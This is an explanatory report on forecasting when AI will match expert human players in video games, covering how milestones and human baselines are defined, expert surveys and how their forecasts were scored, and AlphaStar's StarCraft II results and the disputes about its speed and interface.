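# Forecasting when AI will match expert humans in complex and open-ended video games

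## What counts as expert play, and what a forecast must specify

AI researchers use games to measure how well a machine perceives, plans and acts, because a game is a small, repeatable world that usually has built-in scoring. They started with board games such as backgammon and chess, then moved to video games, where the action rarely stops and each player sees only part of the map. People have also tried to predict when AI would play particular video games as well as strong humans. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016 and collected their predicted dates for 32 milestones, including one for StarCraft. Others have since made predictions about Dota 2 and Minecraft. Enough time has passed to check some of these forecasts, but doing so requires knowing what "as well as strong humans" means and what evidence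 would show that an AI has reached that level, and forecasters often leave both vague.

### Games that define winning and games that don't

In StarCraft, players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight until one side destroys the central building in the other's base. Both games have a fixed win condition, so the program can determine who won. This gives "expert" a natural meaning, since a system that regularly beats expert players is playing at expert level. Matches are easy to score even though the games are enormously complicated and hard to play. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate of 10^1685 possible states for StarCraft, against roughly 10^170 for Go.

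Minecraft places the player in a randomly generated world of blocks and sets no goal. Some players build cathedrals, some breed sheep, and some hunt the Ender Dragon, a boss monster whose death triggers the closing credits. These goals are open-ended, meaning that the game does not impose or score them, or that a player can reach them by very many routes. Killing the dragon is open-ended because of its many routes, but the game registers the dragon's death, so players can still be compared by how long they take. The game has no such measure of how well a player has built a cathedral.

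When a task is open-ended, such as building a cathedral in Minecraft, someone has to judge the result. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BASALT, a set of Minecraft tasks with no reward function, which its organizers score by asking people to compare results. These comparisons can show that one build is better than another, but they can show expert performance only if they include builds by practised humans. Another approach is to choose a measure of progress and a target. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for six simple arcade-style games, some of which have no end. Passing 25 pipes in a flapping-bird game earns the full 100 points, as does eating 85 pieces of food in Snake. The scale is useful for comparing systems, but a score of 100 means only that a player reached the researchers' target, which isn't tied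 to human skill.

### Which humans?

"Human-level" could refer to any rung of a tall ladder.

| Reference point | What one would measure |
|---|---|
| Novice | Score in a first session, after a fixed amount of play |
| Typical player | Median score of a recruited sample or of active players |
| Top percentile | Rank among everyone on the game's public ladder |
| Professional | Results against people who compete for a living |
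| Record | Best verified score or completion time |

Standards for human play can be very far apart. Researchers who train AI on old Atari console games commonly report a normalized score, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human baseline. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) put the world records for 58 games on that scale and found a median of about 4,400%. Rainbow, then a leading Atari system, had a median of about 200% against the usual baseline, which suggests superhuman play, but only 4.2% when the world records were set as 100%. Time limits explain some of that gap, since the record holders played for hours and the tests cut Rainbow off after 30 minutes. They probably don't explain most of it, because Rainbow's median rose only from 2.6% to 2.8% when Toromanoff and colleagues removed the limit in their own tests.

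Lower levels of human skill are also hard to define. GameWorld, a set of 170 tasks in 34 browser games, reports a "novice human" who succeeds at 55.3% of tasks and an "expert human" who succeeds at 77.1%, but Luo and colleagues point out that each label stands for one person. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample of 106 people, who played simplified versions of popular commercial games. The best model it tested, from the generation current around the start of 2026, reached 8.5% of the human median. Because each person had only two minutes with each game, the study compares models with typical people who are also beginners. That is a sensible comparison, but it should not be quoted as a comparison with experts.

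For scoring forecasts, "expert level" has to mean playing as well as strong, practised humans on a named measure, such as rank, percentile or win rate. "Record level" means equalling or beating the best human result on record, for example by matching the fastest speedrun time or defeating the champions.

### What kind of player is the machine?

These cases involve two very different kinds of system. Developers train the first kind, a specialist agent, to play one game, usually by reinforcement learning. The system tries actions, receives a numerical reward when things go well (a point scored, a match won), and adjusts itself so that the rewarded choices become more likely. In a two-sided game it also needs opponents. Self-play provides them by having the system practise against copies or earlier versions of itself, so the opposition improves as it does. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro built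 at IBM, learned backgammon this way in the early 1990s, and its last version lost a 40-game series to a former world champion by a single point.

A general model, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude, is a large neural network trained on vast amounts of text, images and code. It was not designed for the game in question. It may have learned a great deal about the game from guides and forum posts but have no practice at moving a character around.

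A general model also can't play without a harness, the software that feeds it the game state, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The harness can greatly affect how well the model plays. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment with the dungeon game NetHack in which supplying a library of ready-made skills nearly tripled how far a model got without extra training. They write that, in general, a score "describes the configured system, not just its base model". Any forecast about "AI" playing a game is likewise about a model and its harness.

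### The conditions of play

Canaan and colleagues sorted the complaints that players and journalists had made about earlier contests between humans and machines. The complaints concerned whether both sides had the same information and controls, whether they had comparable practice, knowledge of the game, computing power and common sense, and whether both could tire or panic. The paper concludes that a completely fair match would require a machine that is more or less a flesh-and-blood person. That seems right, but it matters less for forecasting, because a forecast has to state the conditions of the match and those conditions need not be fair.

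The interface is how a player sees and acts. A human looks at a screen and moves a mouse, while a machine may receive a list of every unit's position and health and reply with a command like "attack that one". AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, could at first see the whole map at once, except for areas the game would also hide from a human player. Its developers later made it move a camera as humans do.

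A forecast must also specify whether the game pauses while the model chooses an action. General models often take more than ten seconds to choose, and many tests pause the game in the meantime. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) measured the effect of pausing on 100 small generated games that demand timely action. In one, the player types a code on a keyboard whose keys keep drifting around the screen. GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games in real time, 57% when they were slowed 64 times, and 75% when they were paused. Pausing can also reverse a ranking. In the arcade games of Pan and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol, which needed about 19 seconds per response, beat a much faster and simpler decision model called Jev in five of six games when they were paused. When the games ran in real time, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5.

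A forecast must specify whether scripts the AI writes count as part of the player. When Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra write code, its live pass rate rose from 9% to 31% because it wrote scripts that watched the screen and clicked for it, within 200 milliseconds in the drifting-keyboard game. Human tournaments have disqualified people for using programmable mice, but a forecast could reasonably either allow or exclude such scripts.

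A forecast must specify a limit on reaction speed, even in a live game. OpenAI gave its Dota system a delay of 200 milliseconds, which is nominally comparable to a human's. The researcher Mike Cook still thought some of its spell interruptions and coordinated attacks looked impossible for people.

A specialist agent may have played far more matches than any human could, and a general model may have been trained on every guide to the game. Ying and colleagues rebuilt their games from scratch partly because developers don't disclose what their models were trained on. How much a player can know in advance also depends on the game's randomness. Minecraft generates each world from a number called a seed, and a player who already knows the seed has no need to explore. Atari games are an extreme case because, in the standard research version, the same inputs always produce the same outcome. A system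 can therefore memorize a winning sequence without learning to react to anything. To prevent this, Toromanoff and colleagues follow earlier researchers in using "sticky actions", where the game repeats the previous input with a probability of 25%.

The number of attempts is the easiest condition to hide, because a video of a success can look the same whether the system succeeded on its only try, once in fifty tries, or after a developer patched the harness between runs. For this reason, Toromanoff and colleagues report averages over 100 consecutive games instead of results from the best system that emerged in training.

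A forecast can specify all this briefly. For example, *AutoPILOT* (2026), a test of a harness for real-time games, limits the model to 2,000 seconds of game time, 100 tool calls (requests to run a piece of software) and 2,000 game inputs. The game keeps running while the model computes its next action.

### Where dates come from

A feasibility forecast predicts when a well-funded team *could* reach a milestone if it tried. An occurrence forecast predicts when someone will reach it and publicly show it. The surveys of AI researchers collect feasibility forecasts. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, told respondents to call a task feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, and to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. This is a good question about technology, but the answers are hard to score because,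 if nobody attempts the milestone, it may be out of reach or just uninteresting to laboratories. For the same milestone, the occurrence date should be no earlier than the feasibility date, and sometimes much later.

Survey answers also depend on how the question is phrased. In 2023, half of the respondents gave the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, and the other half gave the chance of it happening within a fixed number of years. The two questions are logically equivalent, but for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the first group's 50% point was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. The researchers averaged the two results because nobody knows which framing is more accurate.

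Prediction markets are another source of forecast dates. Traders buy contracts that pay, for example, one dollar if an event happens. A price of 30 cents then corresponds roughly to a 30% chance, though this estimate can be badly wrong when there is little trading. Because payouts depend on the outcome, a market needs resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether the forecast came true.

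Trend extrapolation appears to avoid relying on opinion. A forecaster plots past results, fits a curve and reads off when it crosses the target. People now do this with the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In the method's favor, Grace and colleagues cite a long-term study in which crude statistical extrapolation predicted better than political experts did. But every point on the curve has to come from comparable conditions. If the data mix paused games with live ones, the slope may reflect a change in the rules.

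### Scoring a forecast

One Atari milestone shows how much a forecast can depend on the level of human play it specifies. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers surveyed in 2016 gave the milestone a 50% chance by late 2033. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark in a March 2020 paper, and the milestone was counted as met more than thirteen years before that date. Yet *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues that this benchmark is far below the best human play and that systems of Agent57's generation were not superhuman. A forecast question about beating human world records would have stayed open after the same result.

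Once a question has an answer, the usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes. An outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better.

- Forecasts of 80% and 30%: ((0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)²) / 2 = (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065
- Forecasts of 50% and 50%: ((0.5 − 1)² + (0.5 − 0)²) / 2 = (0.25 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.25

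A forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. One who says 90% and is wrong scores 0.81 on that question. The formula needs a probability for a definite deadline, so "50% by late 2033" can't be scored for 2020 without the rest of the forecaster's probability curve.

Now take a typical prediction: "AI will master Minecraft by 2028." It names no task, no rung and no conditions, and "by 2028" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. Here is one version that a referee could settle:

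> By 31 December 2028, will an AI system kill the Ender Dragon in at least six of ten consecutive runs of single-player Minecraft (Java Edition, Normal difficulty)? An outside referee draws a new random seed for each run after the developer has frozen the system. The system sees only the screen and acts only through keyboard and mouse, with at most ten inputs per second, while the game runs at normal speed. A run counts only if it beats the median time of twenty people who have each played for at least 500 hours. The question's author measures that median on other seeds and publishes it in advance. The system may be a specialist agent or a general model, and it may use any harness and any scripts it writes, but no human may intervene. The developer announces the ten runs beforehand and releases full recordings. If no such demonstration exists by the deadline, the answer is no.

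This is an occurrence forecast, with a practised player as the reference point. Another author could defend different numbers. The interface clause matters because AI agents have already killed the dragon through a command interface, without keyboard or mouse input. The question could also be restricted to general models, but the referee would then have to trust the developer's account of the training data.

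The rewritten question also leaves out most of what players love about Minecraft. Someone who meant "master" to include creative building, such as the cathedral, needs a second question. It could ask whether judges who don't know who built what prefer the AI's work to that of practised human builders at least half of the time, on briefs new to both.

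## Expert surveys that predicted game milestones

In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, five of which concerned video games. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS or ICML conferences, two of the main venues in the field, and 352 (21%) responded. Most respondents worked in universities.

A low response rate can distort a survey if enthusiasts answer more often than sceptics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this among the weaknesses of expert surveys. Grace's team tried to limit this bias by not naming the topic in the invitation. They also compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents and found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin.

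For the game questions, the small samples are a bigger worry. Each respondent saw four random milestones, so only 24 people considered StarCraft, and they were not chosen for their knowledge of the game.

### What the game questions asked

The research project AI Impacts ran the survey and published the full wording in *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Respondents estimated when each task would become feasible for a leading lab. The last column below shows when the combined forecast reached 50%, counting from mid-2016.

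| Milestone | What the AI must do | Respondents | 50% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | "Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players" | 39 | 3 years (2019) |
| StarCraft | "Beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time", working from "a video of the screen" | 24 | 6 years (2022) |
| Quick Atari | "Outperform human novices on 50% of Atari games" with only 20 minutes of practice and no game-specific knowledge | 33 | 6.6 years (early 2023) |
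| All Atari | "Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge" | 38 | 8.8 years (early 2025) |
| Random game | Play "a randomly selected computer game, including difficult ones" like a human novice, after under 10 minutes with it | 44 | 12.4 years (late 2028) |

The random-game milestone has the latest date in the table, even though its human standard is one of the lowest. Respondents apparently thought it harder for AI to pick up an unfamiliar game in ten minutes than to beat champions at a familiar one, even if the system could train on other games beforehand. They gave a similar answer about the board game Go. The survey asked when AI would defeat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 17.6 years. The question included estimates that DeepMind's AlphaGo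 had played about a hundred million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 in his life.

The StarCraft question is also stricter than its short label. It requires the system to play from "a video of the screen", so a system that receives a list of units and their positions doesn't qualify. AlphaStar reached the game's top human league in 2019, but it used structured game data and wasn't shown to beat the very best players half the time. Someone who remembers only "StarCraft, six years" could easily think AlphaStar made the forecast correct.

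### Two ways of asking the same question

The 2016 survey split its respondents between the same two wordings as the 2023 one: "fixed probabilities", which asks for years, and "fixed years", which asks for probabilities. These are the median answers:

| Milestone | Years until 10% / 50% / 90% chance | Chance within 10 / 20 / 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 2 / 4 / 6 | 90% / 95% / 99.5% |
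| StarCraft | 2 / 5 / 10 | 70% / 90% / 99% |
| Quick Atari | 2 / 5 / 10 | 40% / 75% / 95% |
| All Atari | 5 / 10 / 15 | 50% / 60% / 92.5% |
| Random game | 5 / 10 / 15 | 25% / 50% / 80% |

For the quick-Atari milestone, people who named years gave a 90% chance within ten years, while people who named probabilities gave 40%. The corresponding figures were 90% and 70% for StarCraft, and 50% and 25% for the random game. Some of this difference could be chance, since each StarCraft figure comes from about a dozen people.

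AI Impacts reports that respondents "consistently" gave later forecasts under the fixed-years wording. But Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked ten of the milestones at the ten-year mark and found that the fixed-years forecasts were later for five, the same for three and earlier for two. All Atari was one of the three that matched, but its forecasts differed at longer horizons. One group gave it a 90% chance within 15 years and the other only 60% within 20.

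Grace's team combined the two groups' answers by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaging the curves, and finding when the average curve reached 50%. The result can differ from the typical answer. For Angry Birds, the combined forecast was three years, but the median answer among respondents who named a year was four.

### Scoring the forecasts

Levermore mainly wanted to grade all 32 milestones. He used the fixed-probabilities medians because none of the fixed-years deadlines had arrived by early 2023, six and a half years after the survey. A "feasible" task is one that a lab could complete within a year, so he subtracted a year and scored the forecasts as they stood at 5.5 years. He then checked whether anyone had publicly reached each milestone.

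For example, the median forecasts for Angry Birds were 50% at four years and 90% at six. Levermore rounded down to the last stated probability, which gives 50% at 5.5 years. He judged that AI had not reached the milestone, so the outcome is 0 and the squared error is (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25, which goes into the average over all 32 milestones.

Rounding reduced the experts' error here. A straight line between their two answers gives about 80% at 5.5 years, for a squared error of (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Researchers were also actively pursuing the Angry Birds milestone through a regular AI competition. *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (2018) cites players built on simulation and search, on hand-written knowledge bases and on Bayesian regression. However, a public competition is not the determined attempt by a leading lab that the definition of "feasible" assumes.

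In his first version, Levermore counted ten milestones as met and gave the experts a Brier score of 0.19. Two days later he changed his verdict on two of them, which raised the score to 0.21. He changed StarCraft from met to unmet, and "Explain" from unmet to met. "Explain" required an AI that could explain its moves to a layman's satisfaction in any game it played well.

It would be natural to suppose that the StarCraft change hurt the experts' score, but it had no effect. Levermore's rule put the StarCraft forecast at 50%, which contributes 0.25 either way:

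- StarCraft: (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 before, (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 after
- Explain: (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 before, (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 after
- All 32 milestones: 6.00 / 32 = 0.19 before, 6.80 / 32 = 0.21 after

The whole increase came from "Explain". Angry Birds and quick Atari were also at 50%, so Levermore could have reversed his verdict on three of the five video-game milestones without changing the score.

### The Atari milestone that both sides can claim

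All Atari is different because the experts gave it only a 10% chance of being met within 5.5 years. Levermore marked the milestone as unmet in 2023, but *Forecasting AI Progress* credits Agent57 with meeting it in 2020. If Levermore had counted it as met, the experts' overall score would have risen from 0.21 to 0.24, and their average on the five video-game milestones from 0.15 to 0.31.

The wording supports both verdicts. "All Atari games" could mean the 57 games in the standard research benchmark, which Agent57's developers used, or the hundreds of titles released for the console. Supporters of Agent57 can fairly reply that the survey's standard was professional testers, so the much higher scores of world-record holders are irrelevant. They can also point out that this milestone, unlike the one for quick Atari, had no limit on practice.

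The survey's published figure of 8.8 years puts the 50% point in early 2025. (*Forecasting AI Progress* gives late 2033 for the same survey, which doesn't match that figure.) If Agent57 counts, AI reached the milestone about five years before the 50% point, and the experts look too cautious. If it doesn't count, and nothing since has met the stricter reading, the 50% point has passed and the experts look too optimistic.

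Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has asked a narrower question that avoids part of this dispute. It asked when an AI will learn Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare, from a limited amount of play. The question names one game, so forecasters can't disagree about "all", and the limit on practice excludes systems that need years' worth of playing time.

### Asking again in 2022, 2023 and 2024

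AI Impacts repeated the survey with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. According to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, and the game milestones were worded nearly the same way. Repeating the wording helps measure how opinion changes, but it also meant asking researchers in 2023, three years after Agent57, how many years remained until AI would beat professional testers at Atari. A respondent who thought AI had already done this would answer very differently from one who had never heard of Agent57, and neither answer would be very useful as a forecast.

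Forecasts for most of the narrow milestones moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, according to AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 results. The forecast for "high-level machine intelligence", the survey's term for machines that outdo human workers at every task, moved more. In 2016 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2061. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives 2059 for the second survey, and the 2023 respondents moved the date to 2047.

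AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its headline results concern machine intelligence and the effects of advanced AI rather than games. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the date for a 50% chance of machine intelligence had moved again, to 2042, and that the response rate was 10%, about half that of 2016. The survey's organizers think it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journals used to draw the sample. This is a serious weakness for feasibility forecasts in particular, because these researchers are the most likely to know what a well-funded lab could do within a year.

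### Were the experts any good?

Scott Alexander opens *Through a Glass Darkly*, his essay on the survey, with a flattering account of it. He jokes that nobody predicted the AI revolution "except for the 352 experts who were asked to predict ...".

Levermore estimated that the experts expected about nine of the 32 milestones to have happened by early 2023, and he counted ten that had. He also tested whether their forecasts were systematically early or late. Stretching all the forecasts by a factor of 1.5 worsened the score from 0.21 to 0.27, and shrinking them by the same factor worsened it to 0.29. When he shuffled the forecasts among the milestones at random, the score was 0.31, though he did this only once. He concluded that readers should trust the experts' remaining forecasts slightly more than before.

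"Slightly" is right, and perhaps generous. A forecaster who knew only that about nine of the 32 milestones would happen, and gave each one a 28% chance, would have scored about 0.22, almost the same as the experts. Drawing straight lines between the experts' stated points also gives about 0.22, so Levermore's rounding doesn't explain the result. The experts were good at predicting how many milestones would happen overall, but on this measure their opinions about *which* would come first added almost no accuracy.

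Video games were one of the areas where the experts' forecasts were wrong. Under Levermore's rule, seven milestones had a 50% chance of being met, and he judged that AI had met three of them. The other four were StarCraft, Angry Birds, quick Atari and folding laundry. AI had also met six of the 24 milestones with a 10% chance, including writing simple Python programs and transcribing speech. He observed that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in text and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics. Poker was an exception, since the experts gave it a 90% chance and he judged that AI had met it.

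Critics of the surveys also complain that researchers' predicted dates for milestones barely change from one survey to the next, or that AI has already met the milestones. The first complaint fits the machine intelligence forecasts from 2016 to 2022, but not later ones. The second is a real problem for the game milestones, though mostly because of how the questionnaire is written. A survey can fix this by first asking respondents whether AI has already done the task and, if so, which system did it.

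The fixed-years forecasts, which Levermore had to leave out, reached their first deadline in mid-2026. His verdicts on the video-game milestones are more than three years old, and some may be out of date. The random-game verdict still seemed correct at the start of 2026, when the best model that Ying and colleagues tested on unfamiliar games scored far below typical beginners. If all five verdicts still held at the deadline, the fixed-years group would score 0.35 on these milestones and the fixed-probabilities group 0.59 at the same ten-year mark. Counting Agent57 as a success on all Atari would change neither score, because both groups gave that milestone exactly 50%. Both scores would be worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, but the fixed-years group, which named probabilities, would do much better than the fixed-probabilities group, which named years.

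## StarCraft II and AlphaStar

In November 2016, a few months after the first expert survey, DeepMind and the game's maker, Blizzard, announced a joint research project on StarCraft II. Their system, AlphaStar, beat a professional in December 2018 and reached the top league of the public ladder the following summer. Players and researchers disagreed about how it saw the map and how fast it could act, and whether some StarCraft forecasts came true depends on who was right.

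### What makes the game hard

In a standard match, two players each choose one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg) and start with a small base and a few workers. Each race has different units and buildings.

StarCraft II players see only the ground near their own units and buildings, so they have to send scouts to learn what the opponent is doing. The game advances every 45 milliseconds, whether or not a player has acted. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a match of about ten minutes as tens of thousands of steps and thousands of actions. At each step a player decides what to do, which units should do it, and where. With AlphaStar's controls, that comes to about 10^26 options, compared with the few dozen usually available in a chess position.

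Decisions in StarCraft II also take time to show their effects. A worker built in the first minute leaves less money for soldiers and earns it back only later, and the game is won or lost only at the end. This delay makes it hard for a system to learn by trial and error. If a system has learned to fight well with ground units, it will use aircraft clumsily at first and lose games, so it will probably stop building them long before it learns to use them well.

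StarCraft II has no single best strategy, because every strategy loses to some other, as in rock-paper-scissors. A system that practises only against itself can move from one strategy to its counter, then to the counter's counter, and end up back where it started.

### How AlphaStar learned

DeepMind first trained a neural network to imitate human players by predicting each action they took in 971,000 recorded games, all by players in the top 22% of the ladder. The network also received a summary of the player's strategy, such as the first 20 units and buildings they made, which helped it learn many styles of play. A version trained only by imitation ranked above 84% of players on the ladder.

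AlphaStar then improved through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Because the reward came only at the end of a game, part of the system estimated the likely result at each moment, and training made an action more likely if the game then went better than estimated. Training also penalized AlphaStar for straying far from the imitation network, and sometimes rewarded it for following a strategy from a human game. Human data made a large difference in a smaller version of the experiment, where AlphaStar reached a test rating of 1,540 with these links to human play and only 149 with no human data. The game's built-in "very easy" opponent rated 418.

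To stop the training from going in circles, DeepMind created a league of agents with different jobs:

- **Main agents**, one for each race, try to beat everyone, including frozen copies of past players.
- **Main exploiters** look for weaknesses in the current main agents.
- **League exploiters** look for strategies that nobody in the league can beat.

An exploiter can be useful without being good in general. If it perfects one sneaky early attack, the main agents have to learn to stop it. DeepMind periodically reset the exploiters to the imitation network so that they would find new tricks.

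The league also gave main agents more games against difficult opponents. If a main agent beats an opponent with probability x, the usual rule gives that opponent a weight of (1 − x)^p, where a higher p puts more emphasis on difficult opponents. An opponent that the agent always beats gets a weight of zero. With p = 2, three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time have weights of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so they get about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games.

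In the smaller experiment, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' test rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

The full league trained 12 agents for 44 days: three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters. Each agent used 32 TPUs, Google's specialized AI processors, and ran 16,000 matches at a time, for a total of 384 TPUs and 192,000 simultaneous matches. The finished system could play on a single consumer graphics card.

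### Ten wins and a loss

An earlier version, which DeepMind had trained for up to 14 days, was the first to play professionals. It played only Protoss against Protoss, on one map. On 12 December 2018 it beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch, who normally played Zerg rather than Protoss, 5-0. A week later, after more training, it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a Protoss specialist, 5-0. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of these results, ranks MaNa among the ten strongest Protoss players.

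In both series, AlphaStar received a list of all visible units and their properties, so it did not need to move a camera. It sent commands directly to the game instead of using a mouse. It averaged about 280 actions per minute and took about 350 milliseconds to react.

The professionals also faced a different agent in every game. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, counts 11 agents across these ten games and a later exhibition. After a loss, a professional can usually look for a weakness in the opponent to use in the next game, but here the next game was against a different agent.

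DeepMind announced the wins on 24 January 2019 and showed MaNa playing a new prototype live. This version had to move a camera and saw about one screen's worth of detail at a time, though it still received data about units instead of an image. MaNa found that the prototype handled its units badly when he harassed its base, so he kept harassing it and won.

Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* pointed out that AlphaStar was beaten as soon as it lost one of its superhuman advantages, but the prototype in that live match had also trained for only seven days. Korzekwa notes that the agents with about that much training, which had beaten TLO, lost 94% of their training games against the agents that beat MaNa. The live match therefore can't show how much the camera mattered. The imitation networks in the paper by Vinyals and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison.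 They beat the built-in "Elite" opponent 96% of the time without a camera and 87% with one.

### The argument about speed

In its announcement, DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Five days later, it added that TLO's average was high because he used rapid-fire hotkeys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

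Average actions per minute was the wrong measure for comparing MaNa with AlphaStar. Korzekwa, a researcher at AI Impacts, found from the recordings that in the second game MaNa peaked at 615 actions per minute over five seconds, compared with 495 for AlphaStar. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them orders. AlphaStar was fastest during the battle that probably decided the game, and its commands needed precise timing.

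Korzekwa then examined 15 games between professionals. In combat, they usually peaked at around 200 to 350 actions per minute, and he couldn't confirm that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 with combat commands alone. In every win against MaNa, AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more in a burst of combat, and it never misclicked. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he had to judge by eye which actions belonged to combat and says he isn't an expert player. His evidence is a good reason to reject DeepMind's explanation of the December wins, but it doesn't show whether a slower AlphaStar would have lost.

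### The anonymous ladder games

DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (2019) explains that DeepMind changed the rules before AlphaStar played the public. The new version used a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, including camera movements. DeepMind worked out these limits with TLO. The game's own counter can count one of these actions as up to three, so the cap allows up to 792 actions per minute on that counter. As Protoss, AlphaStar peaked at 587 effective actions per minute, compared with 1,814 for human players, although its average was slightly higher than theirs (187 against 165). It needed about 110 milliseconds to process what it saw and act. It also set the time of its next observation, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could react late to a surprise.

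The games took place on the European server in the summer of 2019, against people who had agreed that they might face AlphaStar but didn't know when they were playing it. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, some players worked it out after noticing three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games and seeing actions in the recordings that looked nearly impossible for a person. DeepMind then began switching accounts. The final version of AlphaStar played 30 games with each race.

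| Race | Wins in 30 games | Rating | Ranked players below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 | 99.76% |

All three ratings were in Grandmaster, the top league, and on average AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 players.

These results rebut much of the complaint about speed. In the smaller experiment, halving AlphaStar's action limit barely changed its test rating (1,536 instead of 1,540), and removing the limit lowered the rating to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that a faster agent spends its training refining unit control and learns fewer strategies. However, the test opponents were other AI agents, and people may be worse at coping with speed.

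AlphaStar still didn't have to interpret an image as human players do, could select any set of units at once, and could aim more accurately than a person at places outside its camera view. TLO called the new conditions very fair, but he was one of the paper's authors.

The anonymity probably helped AlphaStar too. Its opponents didn't know to look for a machine's weaknesses, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ladder games didn't measure how it would do against people who played it repeatedly. In games that players believed they had played against it, Korzekwa saw it trap its own units behind buildings and keep using tactics that were failing. MaNa also said he could still spot some of its flaws.

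### Scoring the forecast three ways

A forecast that AI would beat a professional StarCraft II player came true in December 2018 if it placed no limits on how the AI saw the map or how fast it acted. If the forecast required the AI to use a camera, the December wins don't count, and the version of AlphaStar that did use one lost its exhibition game to MaNa. The final version often met professionals on the ladder and presumably beat some of them, but those were single games against opponents who didn't know they were playing AlphaStar.

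AlphaStar reached the top 0.2% of ranked players in 2019, this time with a camera and a cap on its actions. Whether this result satisfies a forecast about the top 0.2% depends on the forecast's wording, because AlphaStar qualified on average and with two of its races, but its Zerg rating put it in the top 0.24%.

AlphaStar never became good enough to beat the best player regularly. Scientific American reported that it couldn't beat the world's best player, and the StarCraft AI researcher Dave Churchill said it was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". DeepMind nevertheless considered the StarCraft challenge complete.

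A system in the top 0.1% of players can still lose nearly every game to someone ranked higher. TLO's rating was 6,336, higher than AlphaStar's with any race. The paper approximates the chance of winning as Φ((r₁ − r₂) / 568), where r₁ and r₂ are the two players' ratings and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By that formula, AlphaStar would beat TLO in about 46% of games as Protoss, 31% as Terran and 19% as Zerg. Against a hypothetical opponent rated 7,000, its Protoss version would win about 10%.

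The third reading is also the closest to the 2016 survey's question, which required play from screen video as well. After the January announcement, Korzekwa put a similar question to friends, colleagues and members of a Facebook group, asking when the public would see a system that uses only screen pixels, acts at human speed, and is very clearly better than the best players. The median of the 20 usable responses was two years, or about early 2021. AlphaStar's ladder version met, at most, the speed condition.

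### How long AI took to cross the human range

In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, written for AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2020) estimates that AI took about 21 years to get from the level of a human beginner to that of a top professional at StarCraft, although the dates he gives, 1998 and 2018, are 20 years apart.

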